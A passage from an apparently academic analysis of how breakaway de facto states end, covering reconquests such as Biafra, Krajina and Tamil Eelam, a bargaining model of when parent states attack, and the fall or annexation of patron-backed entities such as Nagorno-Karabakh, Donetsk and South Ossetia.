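France never recognised Biafra, but from 1968 it sent arms through Gabon and the Ivory Coast, reportedly 200 tons a week at the peak. In September 1968 Biafra had shrunk to a small rectangle with two makeshift airfields and seemed close to collapse. By the end of the year the new weapons had allowed it to counterattack and retake the town of Okigwi. Thomas and Falola conclude that French aid prolonged the war but was never enough to win it. On that reading, the aid helped Biafra survive for about sixteen more months,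 during which people continued to starve.

Biafra also weakened from within. Its Ibibio, Efik and Ijaw minorities lived near the borders, where the first battles took place. Igbo leaders blamed them for the early defeats and accused them of sabotage. By May 1969 Biafra held about a tenth of its original territory. Nigeria's last offensive began on 17 November 1969 and met little resistance. Owerri, the last large town, fell on 9 January 1970. Ojukwu flew out two days later, and on 12 January his chief of staff, Philip Effiong, announced the surrender on the radio, just over two and a half years after Biafra seceded.

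Many Igbos had expected a massacre, but Gowon declared that there were no victors and no vanquished, and granted an amnesty to the separatist soldiers. There was some looting and violence at first, but the government held no mass trials. Nothing outside Nigeria forced Gowon to be generous. The Biafrans had fought on for years partly because they believed surrender would mean their destruction, so his leniency matters for the commitment problem.

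### Republika Srpska Krajina, 1991–1995

Krajina began as a rebellion by Croatia's Serb minority. In August 1990 Serbs around the town of Knin blocked the roads with logs to keep the Croatian police out. When Croatia moved towards independence in 1991, the Yugoslav army increasingly fought on the Serbs' side, and by the end of the year Serb forces held more than a quarter of the country. They expelled an estimated 170,000 to 250,000 Croats and killed hundreds. A ceasefire in January 1992 stopped most of the fighting, and UN peacekeepers took up positions between the two armies.

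Croatia used the ceasefire to build an army. It had formed a national guard only in May 1991, and that September the UN placed an arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia. The Croats took their first heavy weapons from besieged Yugoslav barracks and bought more on the black market. The United States also directed them to Military Professional Resources Incorporated, an American consultancy that trained and advised their army under a licence from the Pentagon. The firm denied helping to plan any attack. Croatia also kept making limited attacks across the ceasefire line. In January 1993, for instance, it retook a strip of land near the Adriatic coast.

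Krajina's economy could not support its army, so the territory depended on Serbia for money, fuel and officers. As late as May 1995, Belgrade sent a Yugoslav general, Mile Mrkšić, to command its forces. But this support was intermittent. The Yugoslav army had withdrawn most of its troops to Bosnia in 1992, and Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, increasingly wanted the UN to lift its sanctions on his country. Krajina's leaders also fought among themselves. Milan Babić and Milan Martić competed for the presidency, and Martić won with Belgrade's backing.

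In early 1995 American, Russian, European and UN mediators proposed the Z-4 plan, which offered Krajina very broad autonomy inside Croatia. Martić refused even to take the document. On 1 May Croatia sent 7,200 soldiers against about 4,000 Serbs in western Slavonia, a separate pocket of Krajina, and captured 558 square kilometres in three days. Martić ordered a rocket attack on Zagreb that killed seven people. Belgrade did not send troops, which showed Croatia that a larger attack might also go unanswered.

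Before the larger attack, Croatia needed to isolate Knin, the capital. In late July, 8,500 Croatian troops crossed into Bosnia and took the town of Bosansko Grahovo, which put them behind Knin and across its main supply road. That month Bosnian Serb forces had murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. Serb troops were also besieging Bihać, a Bosnian government enclave next to Krajina. Western governments feared another massacre there, which gave them a reason to tolerate a Croatian attack that would relieve the enclave.

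Operation Storm began at dawn on 4 August 1995. Croatia attacked Krajina with about 130,000 soldiers along a 630-kilometre front, while Bosnian government troops attacked from Bihać in the rear. Krajina had between 27,000 and 34,000 soldiers, with no room to retreat and no mobile reserve. It had counted on the Bosnian Serb and Yugoslav armies to reinforce it, but neither came. Knin fell on the second day, and Croatia declared the operation over on the evening of 7 August. Croatia had regained 10,400 square kilometres, about 18% of its territory. Between 174 and 211 Croatian soldiers were dead or missing, and 560 Krajina soldiers had died.

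Most of the Serb population left within the same few days. Estimates range from 150,000 to 200,000 people, and *UN court dismisses Serbian, Croatian genocide claims*, a news report in UNHCR's archive, gives the higher number. Croatia says 214 Serb civilians died. Serbian sources list 1,192 civilians as killed or missing, and in court Serbia claimed about 1,700 victims, according to the SENSE Center, which archives reporting from the trials in The Hague. Croatian forces burned and looted houses for months afterwards, and Croatian laws made it hard for the refugees to return.

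The reason the Serbs left is still disputed. Krajina's authorities ordered the evacuation of northern Dalmatia and Lika on 4 August, which supports the Croatian view that they emptied the territory themselves. In 2011 judges at the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected this view. They found that the evacuation orders had "little or no influence", according to IWPR, a news service that covered the trials, and that Croatian shelling had driven people out of four towns. They also found that Croatia had deported at least 20,000 people. They sentenced General Ante Gotovina to 24 years in prison and General Mladen Markač to 18 (UN News, *UN war crimes tribunal convicts two former Croatian generals over atrocities*, 2011).

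The appeal judges overturned both convictions in November 2012, by three votes to two. The trial judges had treated any shell that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal judges found no basis for that limit and, without it, also reversed the finding of deportation. In 2015 the International Court of Justice dismissed the genocide claims that Croatia and Serbia had brought against each other (*The Court rejects Croatia's claim and Serbia's counter-claim*, 2015). The courts therefore held no one criminally responsible for the flight as a whole, although nobody disputes that it happened or that Croatian troops committed many crimes.

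One part of Serb-held Croatia remained, Eastern Slavonia on the Serbian border, which returned later by agreement.

### Tamil Eelam, 1984–2009

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (Tamil Tigers) fought for a separate state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority. *Rebel governance in de facto states* (Florea 2020) dates their de facto state from 1984. The Tigers had border checkpoints, district courts and an appeal court, but they did not run health care or schools. The Sri Lankan government continued to pay many teachers and doctors in the areas under Tiger control. It could therefore see much of what happened there, and the Tigers had less to offer the population than governments such as Somaliland's.

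India was the Tigers' first patron and the only one neighbouring Sri Lanka. After anti-Tamil riots in 1983, Indian intelligence trained and armed several Tamil groups in southern India. But in 1987 India made an agreement with Sri Lanka and sent troops to disarm the separatists. The Tigers fought them, and about 1,200 Indian soldiers died before the last of them left in March 1990. In 1991 a Tiger suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi, the former prime minister who had sent the troops. India banned the organisation the next year and later shared intelligence with Sri Lanka's navy.

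The Tamil Tigers survived this for almost two decades because they had other sources of support. Tamils abroad sent money, partly out of conviction and partly under pressure, and analysts estimated the Tigers' income at 200 to 300 million dollars a year. A fleet of merchant ships carried weapons from Asian markets, and the Tigers' naval wing, the Sea Tigers, brought them ashore. The army took the city of Jaffna in 1995, but the Tigers retook other ground, including the base at Elephant Pass in 2000. Norway mediated a ceasefire in February 2002, when the Tigers held much of the north and parts of the east.

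Three changes after 2002 weakened the Tigers. In March 2004 their eastern commander, known as Colonel Karuna, broke away with several thousand fighters. He complained that the east supplied much of the manpower while northerners held the top posts. The Tigers crushed his revolt within weeks, but the fighters who stayed with him went over to the government, and they knew the Tigers' eastern bases and methods. Across all de facto states, Florea finds that divided movements are less likely to levy regular taxes, but he finds no clear effect on their other institutions. In Tamil Eelam, the split did mostly military damage.

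The Tigers' foreign funding and supply ships came under pressure next. The United States listed the Tigers as terrorists in 1997 and Britain banned them in 2001. Canada and the European Union followed in 2006, which made it harder to collect money from the large Tamil communities there. The Sri Lankan navy then attacked the supply fleet far out at sea, with help from foreign intelligence. By its own account, it sank eight of the Tigers' large supply ships in 2006 and 2007. The Tigers could not easily replace the artillery shells the ships had carried.

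Mahinda Rajapaksa became president in November 2005 on a promise to take a harder line against the Tigers. He won by less than two percentage points, after the Tigers enforced a boycott of the vote in the areas they controlled, where most Tamils would probably have supported his opponent. His government enlarged the army from about 120,000 soldiers to around 200,000 and bought weapons from China, Pakistan and other countries. War resumed in July 2006, after the Tigers closed a sluice gate that supplied water to farmers in government territory. The army had retaken the east by July 2007. It then attacked the north from several directions at once, so that the Tigers could not move their best units from one threatened place to another, as they had in earlier campaigns.

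Kilinochchi, the Tigers' administrative capital, fell on 2 January 2009. The Tigers retreated towards the coast, forced civilians to go with them and shot at people who tried to leave. A panel of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General later estimated that this trapped about 330,000 people. The government declared a series of "no fire zones" for them, but according to the panel the army shelled these zones, including hospitals. The government denied this. On 18 May soldiers killed the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, beside a lagoon near Mullaitivu, and the war ended.

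| Source | Civilian deaths in the final months | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN staff in Sri Lanka, 2009 | About 7,700 | Reports that staff could check, up to 13 May |
| Sri Lankan government census, published 2012 | About 9,000 | Deaths from all causes, missing people excluded |
| UN panel of experts, 2011 | Up to 40,000 | Estimate from several sources the panel thought credible |
| UN internal review, 2012 | Over 70,000 | People unaccounted for, not confirmed deaths |

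The lowest figure is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out the last five days, when the fighting was at its worst, and any death that staff could not confirm. The highest may include people who escaped abroad or were miscounted in population records. The range remains wide because no independent body has been able to investigate freely. The government said that about 6,200 of its troops had died since 2006 and claimed to have killed 22,000 Tigers.

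### Katanga, Chechnya and Anjouan

In three shorter cases, one of the steps took an unusual form.

United Nations troops ended Katanga's secession from Congo. Belgium had large mining interests in the province and supplied it with weapons, administrators and more than 200 officers and soldiers, who led a force of 8,000 to 10,000. The UN's first attempts to remove the foreign soldiers in 1961 went badly. Katangan troops captured an Irish company at Jadotville, and the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, died in a plane crash on his way to ceasefire talks. Belgium then withdrew its regular soldiers and in 1962 joined economic sanctions that cut off mining company payments to the Katangan government. UN troops attacked again at the end of December 1962. According to Thomas and Falola, all meaningful resistance had ended by 30 December, and the secession was formally over by 21 January 1963.

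Russia needed two wars to retake Chechnya. It invaded in December 1994, lost more than 5,000 soldiers by its own count, and withdrew in 1996 after Chechen fighters recaptured the capital, Grozny. The agreement that ended the war postponed a decision on Chechnya's status until the end of 2001. Chechnya's elected president, Aslan Maskhadov, could not control the armed commanders who had won the war, and kidnapping for ransom became common. In August 1999 one of these commanders, Shamil Basayev, led a raid into the neighbouring Russian republic of Dagestan. Russia returned that autumn with more than twice as many troops as in December 1994 and took Grozny in February 2000. It also won over Akhmad Kadyrov, the separatists' former chief mufti, and made him head of the new administration.

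The Comoros needed two attempts to retake Anjouan, an island of about 300,000 people. About 300 Comorian soldiers landed in September 1997, a month after the island declared independence, and the separatists drove them off. Over the next decade of negotiations, Anjouan gained wide autonomy on paper. In 2007 the island's president, Mohamed Bacar, held an election that the national government and the African Union had told him to postpone. In March 2008 about 1,350 African Union soldiers, most of them from Tanzania and Sudan, landed with several hundred Comorians. They took control of the island within about a day, and Bacar fled by boat to the French island of Mayotte.

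| De facto state | Existed for | Earlier failed attempt | Final campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katanga | 2.5 years | UN operation, September 1961 | 4 weeks |
| Biafra | 2.6 years | None; one continuous war | 8 weeks |
| Krajina | 3.6 years | None on a large scale | 4 days |
| Chechnya | 8 years | Russian invasion, 1994–1996 | 4 months |
| Anjouan | 11 years | Comorian landing, 1997 | 1 day |
| Tamil Eelam | 25 years | Indian and Sri Lankan campaigns, 1987–2000 | 34 months |

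The length of the final campaign depended a good deal on whether the defenders had already lost their supplies and allies when the attack began. Krajina and Anjouan fell fastest. In both, the attackers greatly outnumbered the defenders, and no outside force came to the defenders' aid. The final campaigns are counted from the return to war in July 2006 for Tamil Eelam and up to the fall of Grozny for Chechnya.

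### What other states do afterwards

Matsuzato (2023) argues in *Federalization, Land-for-Peace or a War Once More* that the main advantage of reconquest for the parent state is that it is clear-cut. Most governments regard a breakaway state as unlawful, so they accept the result even when they dislike the method. The cases above support him on this point. International judges examined how Croatia had fought in Krajina, but they did not question its right to the territory. On 27 May 2009, nine days after Prabhakaran's death, the UN Human Rights Council passed a resolution that welcomed the end of the war in Sri Lanka and did not call for an international inquiry.

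His argument that reconquest leaves no source of future trouble, partly because it removes the hostile population, is less convincing. Former Katangan soldiers invaded the province from Angola in 1977 and 1978. Chechen insurgents fought on until Russia declared its operation over in 2009, and a new movement for an independent Biafra has been active in Nigeria since 2012. Krajina has been quiet, but most of its Serb population never came back. Where the population stayed, demands for a separate state sometimes continued after reconquest.

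### Why parent states wait, and why they stop waiting

Nigeria waited five weeks before it attacked. Most parent states have taken far longer, and many have never tried. Matsuzato gives two reasons. A parent state is usually richer and better armed than the separatists, but secession damages the parent state's politics and economy, so it may need many years to recover. Some governments also do not really want the territory back. If the two Donbas republics had rejoined Ukraine under the peace accords of 2015, for example, their voters could have changed the outcome of Ukrainian elections.

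In the earlier bargaining example, a ceasefire gave the government 50 of the territory's 100 points, so the government should attack only if it expects more than 50 points from war.

| Situation | Chance of winning | Cost of war | Value of war | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the ceasefire | 60% | 15 | 45 | Wait |
| Army rebuilt | 80% | 15 | 65 | Attack |
| Army rebuilt, but a patron would send troops | 50% | 15 | 35 | Wait |
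| Army rebuilt, but other states would impose sanctions | 80% | 35 | 45 | Wait |

If the cost is 15, the government needs a 65% chance of winning, and if sanctions raise the cost to 35, it needs 85%. A stronger army is therefore not enough when a patron would intervene or other governments would punish the attack. In the summer of 1995 Croatia had a new army, Belgrade had failed to respond in May, and Western governments were more worried about Bihać than about Krajina.

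The example leaves out the effect of time. A government that expects its chance of winning to rise from 80% to 90% in two years may prefer to wait, because the later war would be worth 75 points instead of 65. This helps explain why governments keep waiting even after they become stronger than their opponents. They tend to attack when they expect further waiting to weaken their position. For example, if Bihać had fallen, the Serb troops around it could have gone to defend Krajina, and Croatia would have lost an ally behind Serb lines.

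In several cases the separatists, or people acting from their territory, hastened the offensive against them. Katangan troops fired on UN positions in December 1962, the Tigers closed the sluice gate, Basayev raided Dagestan against Maskhadov's wishes, and Bacar held his forbidden election. How much these acts mattered is uncertain. Sergei Stepashin, Russia's prime minister until August 1999, later said that the government had begun planning an operation in northern Chechnya that March, months before the raid. Sri Lanka was already rearming when the Tigers closed the gate. The provocations may have done more to set the timing of the wars and make them easier to justify than to cause them.

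Several of the attacks came shortly after a change of leadership, which can alter a state's policy within months even though rearming takes years. Rajapaksa took office eight months before the war resumed in Sri Lanka, and Vladimir Putin became prime minister in the same month as the raid on Dagestan. For Katanga, the important change was in Washington, where John F. Kennedy's administration wanted a united Congo and supported the central government with supplies and air transport.

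Separatists can often see the balance shifting, yet they do not settle while they still have something to trade. Krajina's leaders may have refused the Z-4 plan because they believed that Croatia would withdraw the autonomy once they had disarmed, as the commitment problem predicts. Or they may have overestimated their chances, since they still counted on the Bosnian Serb and Yugoslav armies. Babić's behaviour fits the second explanation better. On the eve of Operation Storm he told the American ambassador that he would accept terms based on the plan. Croatia had become no more trustworthy since January, but its army was by then in position.

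Parent states also misjudge the odds. Russia in 1994 and the Comoros in 1997 attacked too early, and each had to wait years for another chance. A list of how de facto states ended includes only the successful reconquests, so it omits failures such as Georgia's. Georgia lost a war over Abkhazia in 1993. In August 2008 it attacked South Ossetia with a much larger army than the separatists had, but Russia sent troops and drove the Georgians out within five days.

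## What happens when the patron state fails, leaves or annexes

A patron state is expected to defend its client, as Russia did in 2008 when its troops drove Georgia out of South Ossetia. But a patron can also lose a war, change its mind or annex the territory. *Does recognition matter?* (2024), a study of how deeply patrons are involved in their clients' governments and armies, covers the seven de facto states that had a patron at the end of 2020. By the end of 2023, three had ceased to exist. Azerbaijan retook Nagorno-Karabakh after Armenia, the territory's patron, had withdrawn, and Russia annexed its own clients, Donetsk and Luhansk. Somaliland, the only de facto state on the study's list without a clear patron, still existed after all three had ended.

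### What a patron supplies

Soldiers are the patron's most visible contribution. Russia stations about 4,000 in Abkhazia and as many in South Ossetia under 49-year agreements, and Turkey says it has about 40,000 in Northern Cyprus. Patrons usually supply weapons and officers too. Donetsk and Luhansk depended entirely on Russia for arms and training. Under Eduard Kokoity, South Ossetia's president from 2001 to 2011, six of the eight defence ministers were career officers from Russia.

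Patrons also fund de facto governments. Abkhazia expected 6 billion roubles (about 74 million dollars) from Russia in 2026, according to *პუტინმა ოკუპირებული აფხაზეთის განვითარების ხელშეწყობის შეთანხმება დაამტკიცა*, a report by Radio Tavisupleba, Radio Free Europe's Georgian service. Three-quarters of that was for social and economic development. The aid agreement also allows Russian money to be used for raises for Abkhazia's prosecutors, emergency workers and state guards.

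Because few countries accept a de facto state's passports, residents need the patron's papers to travel. Russia opened a fast track to citizenship for residents of Donetsk and Luhansk in 2019. Armenia gave Karabakh's residents Armenian passports from 1999. Many assumed this made them citizens, but when they fled to Armenia in 2023, officials told them the passports were only travel documents.

A patron may also guard the border. Russian border troops have patrolled the lines between Georgia and its two breakaway regions since 2009, and have moved South Ossetia's line further into Georgian territory. Georgia's security service recorded 74 unlawful detentions along the two lines in 2025, and 58 cases of fencing or similar work to mark them, nearly all in South Ossetia, according to UA.News' *Rosja pogłębia zależność Abchazji i Osetii Południowej, przygotowując grunt pod ewentualną aneksję*.

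This help does not guarantee obedience. When Vadim Brovtsev, a Russian with no ties to South Ossetia, became its prime minister in 2009, local media accused him of embezzlement until Vladimir Putin told Kokoity to stop the campaign. Patrons are not always loyal either. Russia blockaded Abkhazia in the years after Abkhazia's war with Georgia and became its protector only gradually, from about 2000.

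A patron's promise protects a de facto state mainly by changing what the parent state expects from a war. In the bargaining example, the ceasefire gave the government 50 of the territory's 100 points. Once the government had rebuilt its army, war was worth 65 points to it if the patron stayed out and 35 if the patron sent troops. A government that is unsure what the patron will do must weight each value by its probability.

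| Chance that the patron intervenes, as the government sees it | Value of war | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 | Wait |
| 60% | 47 | Wait |
| 40% | 53 | Attack |
| 10% | 62 | Attack |

A de facto state can become much easier to attack without any change in its own army or government. Building an army takes years, but the parent state's government can lower its estimate of the patron's resolve within weeks, after an election in the patron state, a war elsewhere or a gas contract.

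### Nagorno-Karabakh under Armenian protection

Nagorno-Karabakh was an autonomous region of Soviet Azerbaijan with a mostly Armenian population. In 1988 its local authorities asked Moscow to transfer it to Soviet Armenia, and violence between Armenians and Azerbaijanis followed. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the region declared independence, and the dispute became a war that caused an estimated 25,000 to 30,000 casualties and displaced about a million people. By the ceasefire of 1994, Armenian forces held most of Karabakh and all or part of seven surrounding districts, where the population had been Azerbaijani. These districts gave Karabakh a wide land connection to Armenia and a front line that was easier to defend.

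Karabakh's army had almost 20,000 soldiers in the mid-2000s, about 10,000 of them from Armenia. The Karabakh and Armenian armies were so closely integrated that Armenia needed no separate bases. Armenia never recognised the republic, partly to avoid wrecking the peace talks, but in July 2020 its national security strategy still named Armenia as the guarantor of the Karabakh Armenians' security.

Karabakh also had unusual influence over Armenia, its patron. Its wartime leaders governed Armenia for two decades, so Armenia could hardly have abandoned it in that time. Robert Kocharyan, a former president of Karabakh, was president of Armenia from 1998 to 2008. His successor, Serzh Sargsyan, who had run Karabakh's war effort, governed until protests removed him in 2018.

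Meanwhile the military balance shifted toward Azerbaijan. From 2006 a new pipeline carried its oil to the Mediterranean, and the government spent much of the income on weapons. Russia, Armenia's formal ally, was a major supplier. Nemtsova (2015), reporting from Karabakh, put recent Russian arms sales to Azerbaijan at about $4 billion, including S-300 anti-aircraft missiles. Israel and Turkey sold it drones. In April 2016 Azerbaijan captured several positions in four days of fighting, its first significant gains since 1994.

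### The 44-day war of 2020

Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 with Turkish support. Its drones destroyed much of the Armenian side's armour and air defence, and its infantry advanced through the southern districts, where the land is flatter. On 8 November it took Shusha, a hilltop town that overlooks Karabakh's capital, Stepanakert. Russia mediated a ceasefire that took effect on 10 November. More than 6,500 soldiers from both sides had died.

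Azerbaijan kept the parts of Karabakh it had captured and recovered all the surrounding districts. Armenia had to withdraw its troops and stop supplying weapons. The rest of Karabakh was now an enclave inside Azerbaijan, linked to Armenia only by the Lachin corridor, a strip five kilometres wide. Russia sent 1,960 peacekeepers to guard the corridor and the new front line.

During the war Putin had said that Russia's alliance with Armenia did not apply, because the fighting was not on Armenian territory. The peacekeepers' living conditions also suggested that Russia's commitment was limited. In the De facto states research unit's *How Statelets Die*, Olesya Vartanyan writes that they lived in temporary plastic cabins, whereas Russia had quickly put up permanent buildings in Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The peacekeepers could not bring their families or open accounts at local banks.

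Armenia continued to pay much of Karabakh's budget but completed its military withdrawal in September 2022. Karabakh was left with an estimated 5,500 soldiers, little more than a quarter of its earlier army.

### From the blockade to dissolution

In December 2022 Azerbaijanis who described themselves as environmental activists blocked the road through the Lachin corridor, and the Russian peacekeepers did not clear it. In February 2023 the International Court of Justice ordered Azerbaijan to ensure free movement along the road, but in April Azerbaijan set up a checkpoint on it. By the summer Karabakh had severe shortages of food, fuel and medicine. Luis Moreno Ocampo, the first chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, called the blockade genocide. Azerbaijan rejected the accusation.

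Armenia gave up its claim during the same months. In May 2023 Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan said Armenia was ready to recognise Azerbaijan's territory, including Karabakh, and asked for guarantees for the Armenians living there. By then Armenia had withdrawn its army and its political support.

On 19 September 2023 Azerbaijan blamed the separatists for mine explosions that had killed four police officers and two civilians, and launched what it called a local anti-terrorist operation. Karabakh's leaders surrendered the next day. About 200 soldiers had died on each side. Azerbaijani troops also shot dead several Russian peacekeepers in their car, including the deputy commander. President Ilham Aliyev apologised to Putin, and Russia took no further action.

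Azerbaijan opened the road a few days later, and more than 100,000 people, almost the whole population, left for Armenia within about a week. An explosion at a fuel depot killed about 217 of them, and at least 64 others died on the journey, according to Sevanna Poghosyan's *The Final Chapter of Nagorno-Karabakh Republic* (De facto states research unit, 2023). The local analyst Tigran Grigoryan estimated that as few as 50 Armenians remained.

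On 28 September Karabakh's last president, Samvel Shahramanyan, signed a decree dissolving all its institutions by 1 January 2024. *The Nagorno-Karabakh Republic* (2024) notes that the ceasefire terms required it. Once he was safely in Armenia, Shahramanyan disowned the decree, saying that no document could dissolve a republic created by its people. Some former officials wanted a government in exile, but the speaker of Armenia's parliament called the idea a direct threat to the country's security. Azerbaijan arrested three former presidents of Karabakh and several other officials, and charged most of them with terrorism and creating illegal armed groups.

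As with Krajina in 1995, the reasons for the flight are disputed. Poghosyan and the European Parliament call it ethnic cleansing. Azerbaijan says people left freely and has offered citizenship to those who want to stay or return. A UN mission that arrived at the start of October reported no evidence of violence against civilians, but few Armenians remained by then. The blockade is better evidence of what they expected. They had gone hungry for months under Azerbaijani pressure and then lost a war in a day, so they had little reason to trust a promise of equal rights. In November 2023 the International Court of Justice ordered Azerbaijan to let those who wished to return do so safely.

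### What Armenia and Azerbaijan have agreed since

Armenia and Azerbaijan initialled a peace treaty at the White House on 8 August 2025. It commits both to respecting each other's territorial integrity, renouncing territorial claims and establishing diplomatic relations, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Armenia PM hopes for Azerbaijan peace treaty within 5 years*. The published text does not provide for the return of the Karabakh Armenians, and it requires both countries to drop their cases against each other in international courts.

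By late November 2026 neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan had signed the treaty. Azerbaijan's one remaining condition concerns Armenia's constitution. The preamble refers to the 1990 declaration of independence, which refers to a 1989 decision to unite Armenia with Karabakh. Eurasia Review's *Azerbaijan-Armenia Normalization*, an analysis sympathetic to Azerbaijan, compares the demand with the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, under which Ireland removed its claim to Northern Ireland from its constitution. Pashinyan argues that the treaty already settles territorial claims.

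On 23 November Pashinyan nevertheless published a draft constitution without the reference, and promised to resign if voters reject it. Azerbaijan's foreign minister welcomed the draft the same day and said no other obstacle to signing would remain, according to Report's *Bayramov* (2026). But Pashinyan needs at least six opposition members of parliament to call the referendum, and the opposition parties have refused to help, according to Daily Sabah's *Armenia takes major step for peace with Azerbaijan*. In October he had set a goal of signing and ratifying the treaty before 2031.

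Trade has moved faster. Armenia received 105,000 tonnes of goods through Azerbaijan in the year after November 2025. The two countries have also been planning a road and railway across southern Armenia, called the Trump Route for International Peace and Prosperity.

### Why Karabakh fell

The four main explanations offered for Karabakh's collapse are Armenia's defeat in 2020, Russia's war in Ukraine, Karabakh's geography, and its leaders' refusal to compromise earlier. The order of events is the most useful evidence for distinguishing between them.

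*A "Frozen Conflict" Boils Over* (2024), a report by the American think tank FPRI, argues that the changed balance of power after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 encouraged Azerbaijan to take the rest of Karabakh. The timing fits. Azerbaijani troops took the village of Farukh from the peacekeepers' zone in March 2022, and the blockade and final offensive came later. But Karabakh had already lost most of its territory, much of its army and its border with Armenia in 2020, when Russia was not fighting a full-scale war and still did not defend it.

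Russia's unwillingness to protect Nagorno-Karabakh seems to have mattered more than its distraction by the war in Ukraine. Vartanyan reports that Russia ignored the first serious incidents in the peacekeepers' zone before it invaded Ukraine. She also says that well before 2020 Russian officials wanted to avoid repeating their experience with Georgia, which turned to the West after Russia recognised its breakaway regions. On 22 February 2022, two days before the invasion, Putin and Aliyev signed a declaration of alliance. Russia's other clients were just as exposed to its distraction, yet Georgia did not attack either of its breakaway regions. However, Georgia had a weaker army than Azerbaijan and would have had to fight Russian troops at permanent bases.

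Russia had almost 2,000 troops in Karabakh, although the Georgian political scientist Tornike Sharashenidze told The Insider's *Use of Force* that the main difference was the absence of Russian troops there. The troops did not help, because their presence mattered only if the parent state believed that they would fight. The blockade gave Azerbaijan a low-risk way to test this. For nine months the peacekeepers did not reopen a road that the ceasefire required Russia to guard, so Aliyev had good reason to think there was almost no chance that they would intervene.

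Geography explains how the blockade worked, but Karabakh became so vulnerable only because of the defeat in 2020. For the previous 26 years it was not an enclave, because Armenian forces held the land between it and Armenia. Transnistria still exists even though it lies between Moldova and Ukraine and has no border with Russia.

It is harder to judge whether an earlier compromise would have saved Karabakh. Vartanyan argues that its leaders should have engaged with a Russian plan of 2015, under which they would have returned at least some of the surrounding districts, and that they started serious talks with Azerbaijan only after losing nearly all their leverage. They got nothing for the land they lost in 2020, and Aliyev ruled out any special status for Karabakh as soon as the war ended. But the districts were also Karabakh's best defence. Giving them up for a promise of autonomy or security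 would have exposed it to the commitment problem, since a richer and better-armed Azerbaijan could later have broken the promise, though no evidence shows whether it would have.

The strongest explanation for Karabakh's end is Armenia's defeat, which removed the army that had protected it and left it dependent on Russia, which valued Azerbaijan more. The war in Ukraine probably hastened the end. Vartanyan also concludes that how well a de facto state is governed has very little effect on its survival, because none of Karabakh's institutions helped it. A single case cannot support so general a claim, but better government would hardly have stopped the offensive against Karabakh.

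### Donetsk and Luhansk

Russia was involved in the Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics from the start. The first head of the Donetsk government, Aleksandr Borodai, was a Russian citizen, and so was his defence minister, Igor Girkin, a former officer of Russia's security service. In May 2014 the two entities held independence referendums, although Putin had publicly asked them to postpone the votes. After assassins killed several early leaders, Russia promoted less radical locals who were easier to control. It also supervised both governments through officials in Moscow known as curators. At the end of 2020, four of Donetsk's 20 ministers and six of Luhansk's 19 were Russian citizens.

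Leaders in Donetsk and Luhansk wanted to join Russia, but for eight years it refused. Under the Minsk accords of 2015, the two republics were to return to Ukraine with special status, which would have given Russia lasting influence over Ukrainian politics. Annexation would have ended that prospect and brought heavier sanctions.

Russia recognised the Donetsk and Luhansk people's republics on 21 February 2022 and invaded Ukraine three days later, presenting the invasion as help for them. In early September Ukraine broke through Russian lines in the Kharkiv region and threatened the north of Luhansk. Occupation authorities then held hurried referendums in Donetsk and Luhansk, and also in Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, which had never been de facto states. On 30 September Russia annexed all four regions. The UN General Assembly rejected the annexations by 143 votes to 5.

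Annexation let Russia treat Ukraine's advance as an attack on its own soil. It added little to the sanctions Russia faced, because Western governments had already imposed most of those they were willing to use. The republics had lasted just over seven months after Russia recognised them. *Does recognition matter?* concludes that a patron's recognition does not guarantee survival.

### How unusual these annexations were

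None of the de facto states Florea studied had ended in annexation by 2011. His definition also covers Donetsk and Luhansk. *De Facto States* (2017), his article on the survival of such states, names Donetsk as an example, and his 2020 study of rebel governance treats Luhansk as one.

Scholars had not expected annexation. *The Crimean "Precedent" and Unrecognized States in the Post-Soviet Space* (Sterescu, 2018) summarises the political scientist Liam Anderson's 2011 list of possible outcomes for unrecognised states: recognition, forced return and negotiated return. Florea's 24-month rule leaves out territories that a patron absorbs at once, such as Crimea. A count of zero annexations therefore shows that patrons did not annex territories that had already lasted two years, but it is weak evidence of how often outside powers seize breakaway regions.

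A patron that controls a de facto state has good reasons to delay annexing it. It already has military bases there and influence over the parent state, so annexation adds few benefits. Annexation would also break the norm against conquest, which even governments friendly to the patron may want to defend.

Patrons annexed two de facto states in about 1,050 state-years from 1945 to 2025, a rate of about 0.2% a year. Both were clients of Russia, whose clients (Abkhazia, South Ossetia, Transnistria and, from 2014, Donetsk and Luhansk) existed for a combined 59 state-years from 2012 to 2025. The rate for them is therefore 3.4% a year. At that rate, the chance that Russia annexes at least one of its three remaining clients within ten years is about 64%, or about 40% if the two annexations count as a single event. Both estimates are rough at best because they rest on one decision in one war.

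### South Ossetia and Abkhazia in 2026

South Ossetia's leaders have long wanted to unite with North Ossetia, a republic within Russia. In 2015 they signed a treaty of "alliance and integration" with Russia, and two years later some South Ossetian army units joined the Russian armed forces. Abkhazia's 2014 treaty with Russia had a more cautious title, "alliance and strategic partnership", and the Abkhaz government rejected a plan for a common defence infrastructure under Russian command.

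On 9 May 2026 South Ossetia's president, Alan Gagloyev, signed another treaty with Putin. Citizens of each side may now hold government posts in the other without having to live there first. They also have equal rights to own property, and the two sides will align their tax and civil law and gradually join their energy and transport systems. In JAMnews' *Agreement between so-called South Ossetia and Russia amounts to de facto annexation*, the Georgian lawyer Tamta Mikeladze argues that little remains except formal incorporation.

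Events over the following months strengthened her argument. South Ossetia's prime minister resigned on 8 June to make way for Marat Kambolov, a former Russian deputy minister of education with no previous ties to the territory. Gagloyev then resigned to become an adviser to Putin. In his farewell address, he called for South Ossetia to "reunite with Great Russia" (The Moscow Times, *South Ossetian Leader Steps Down to Become Putin Adviser*, 2026).

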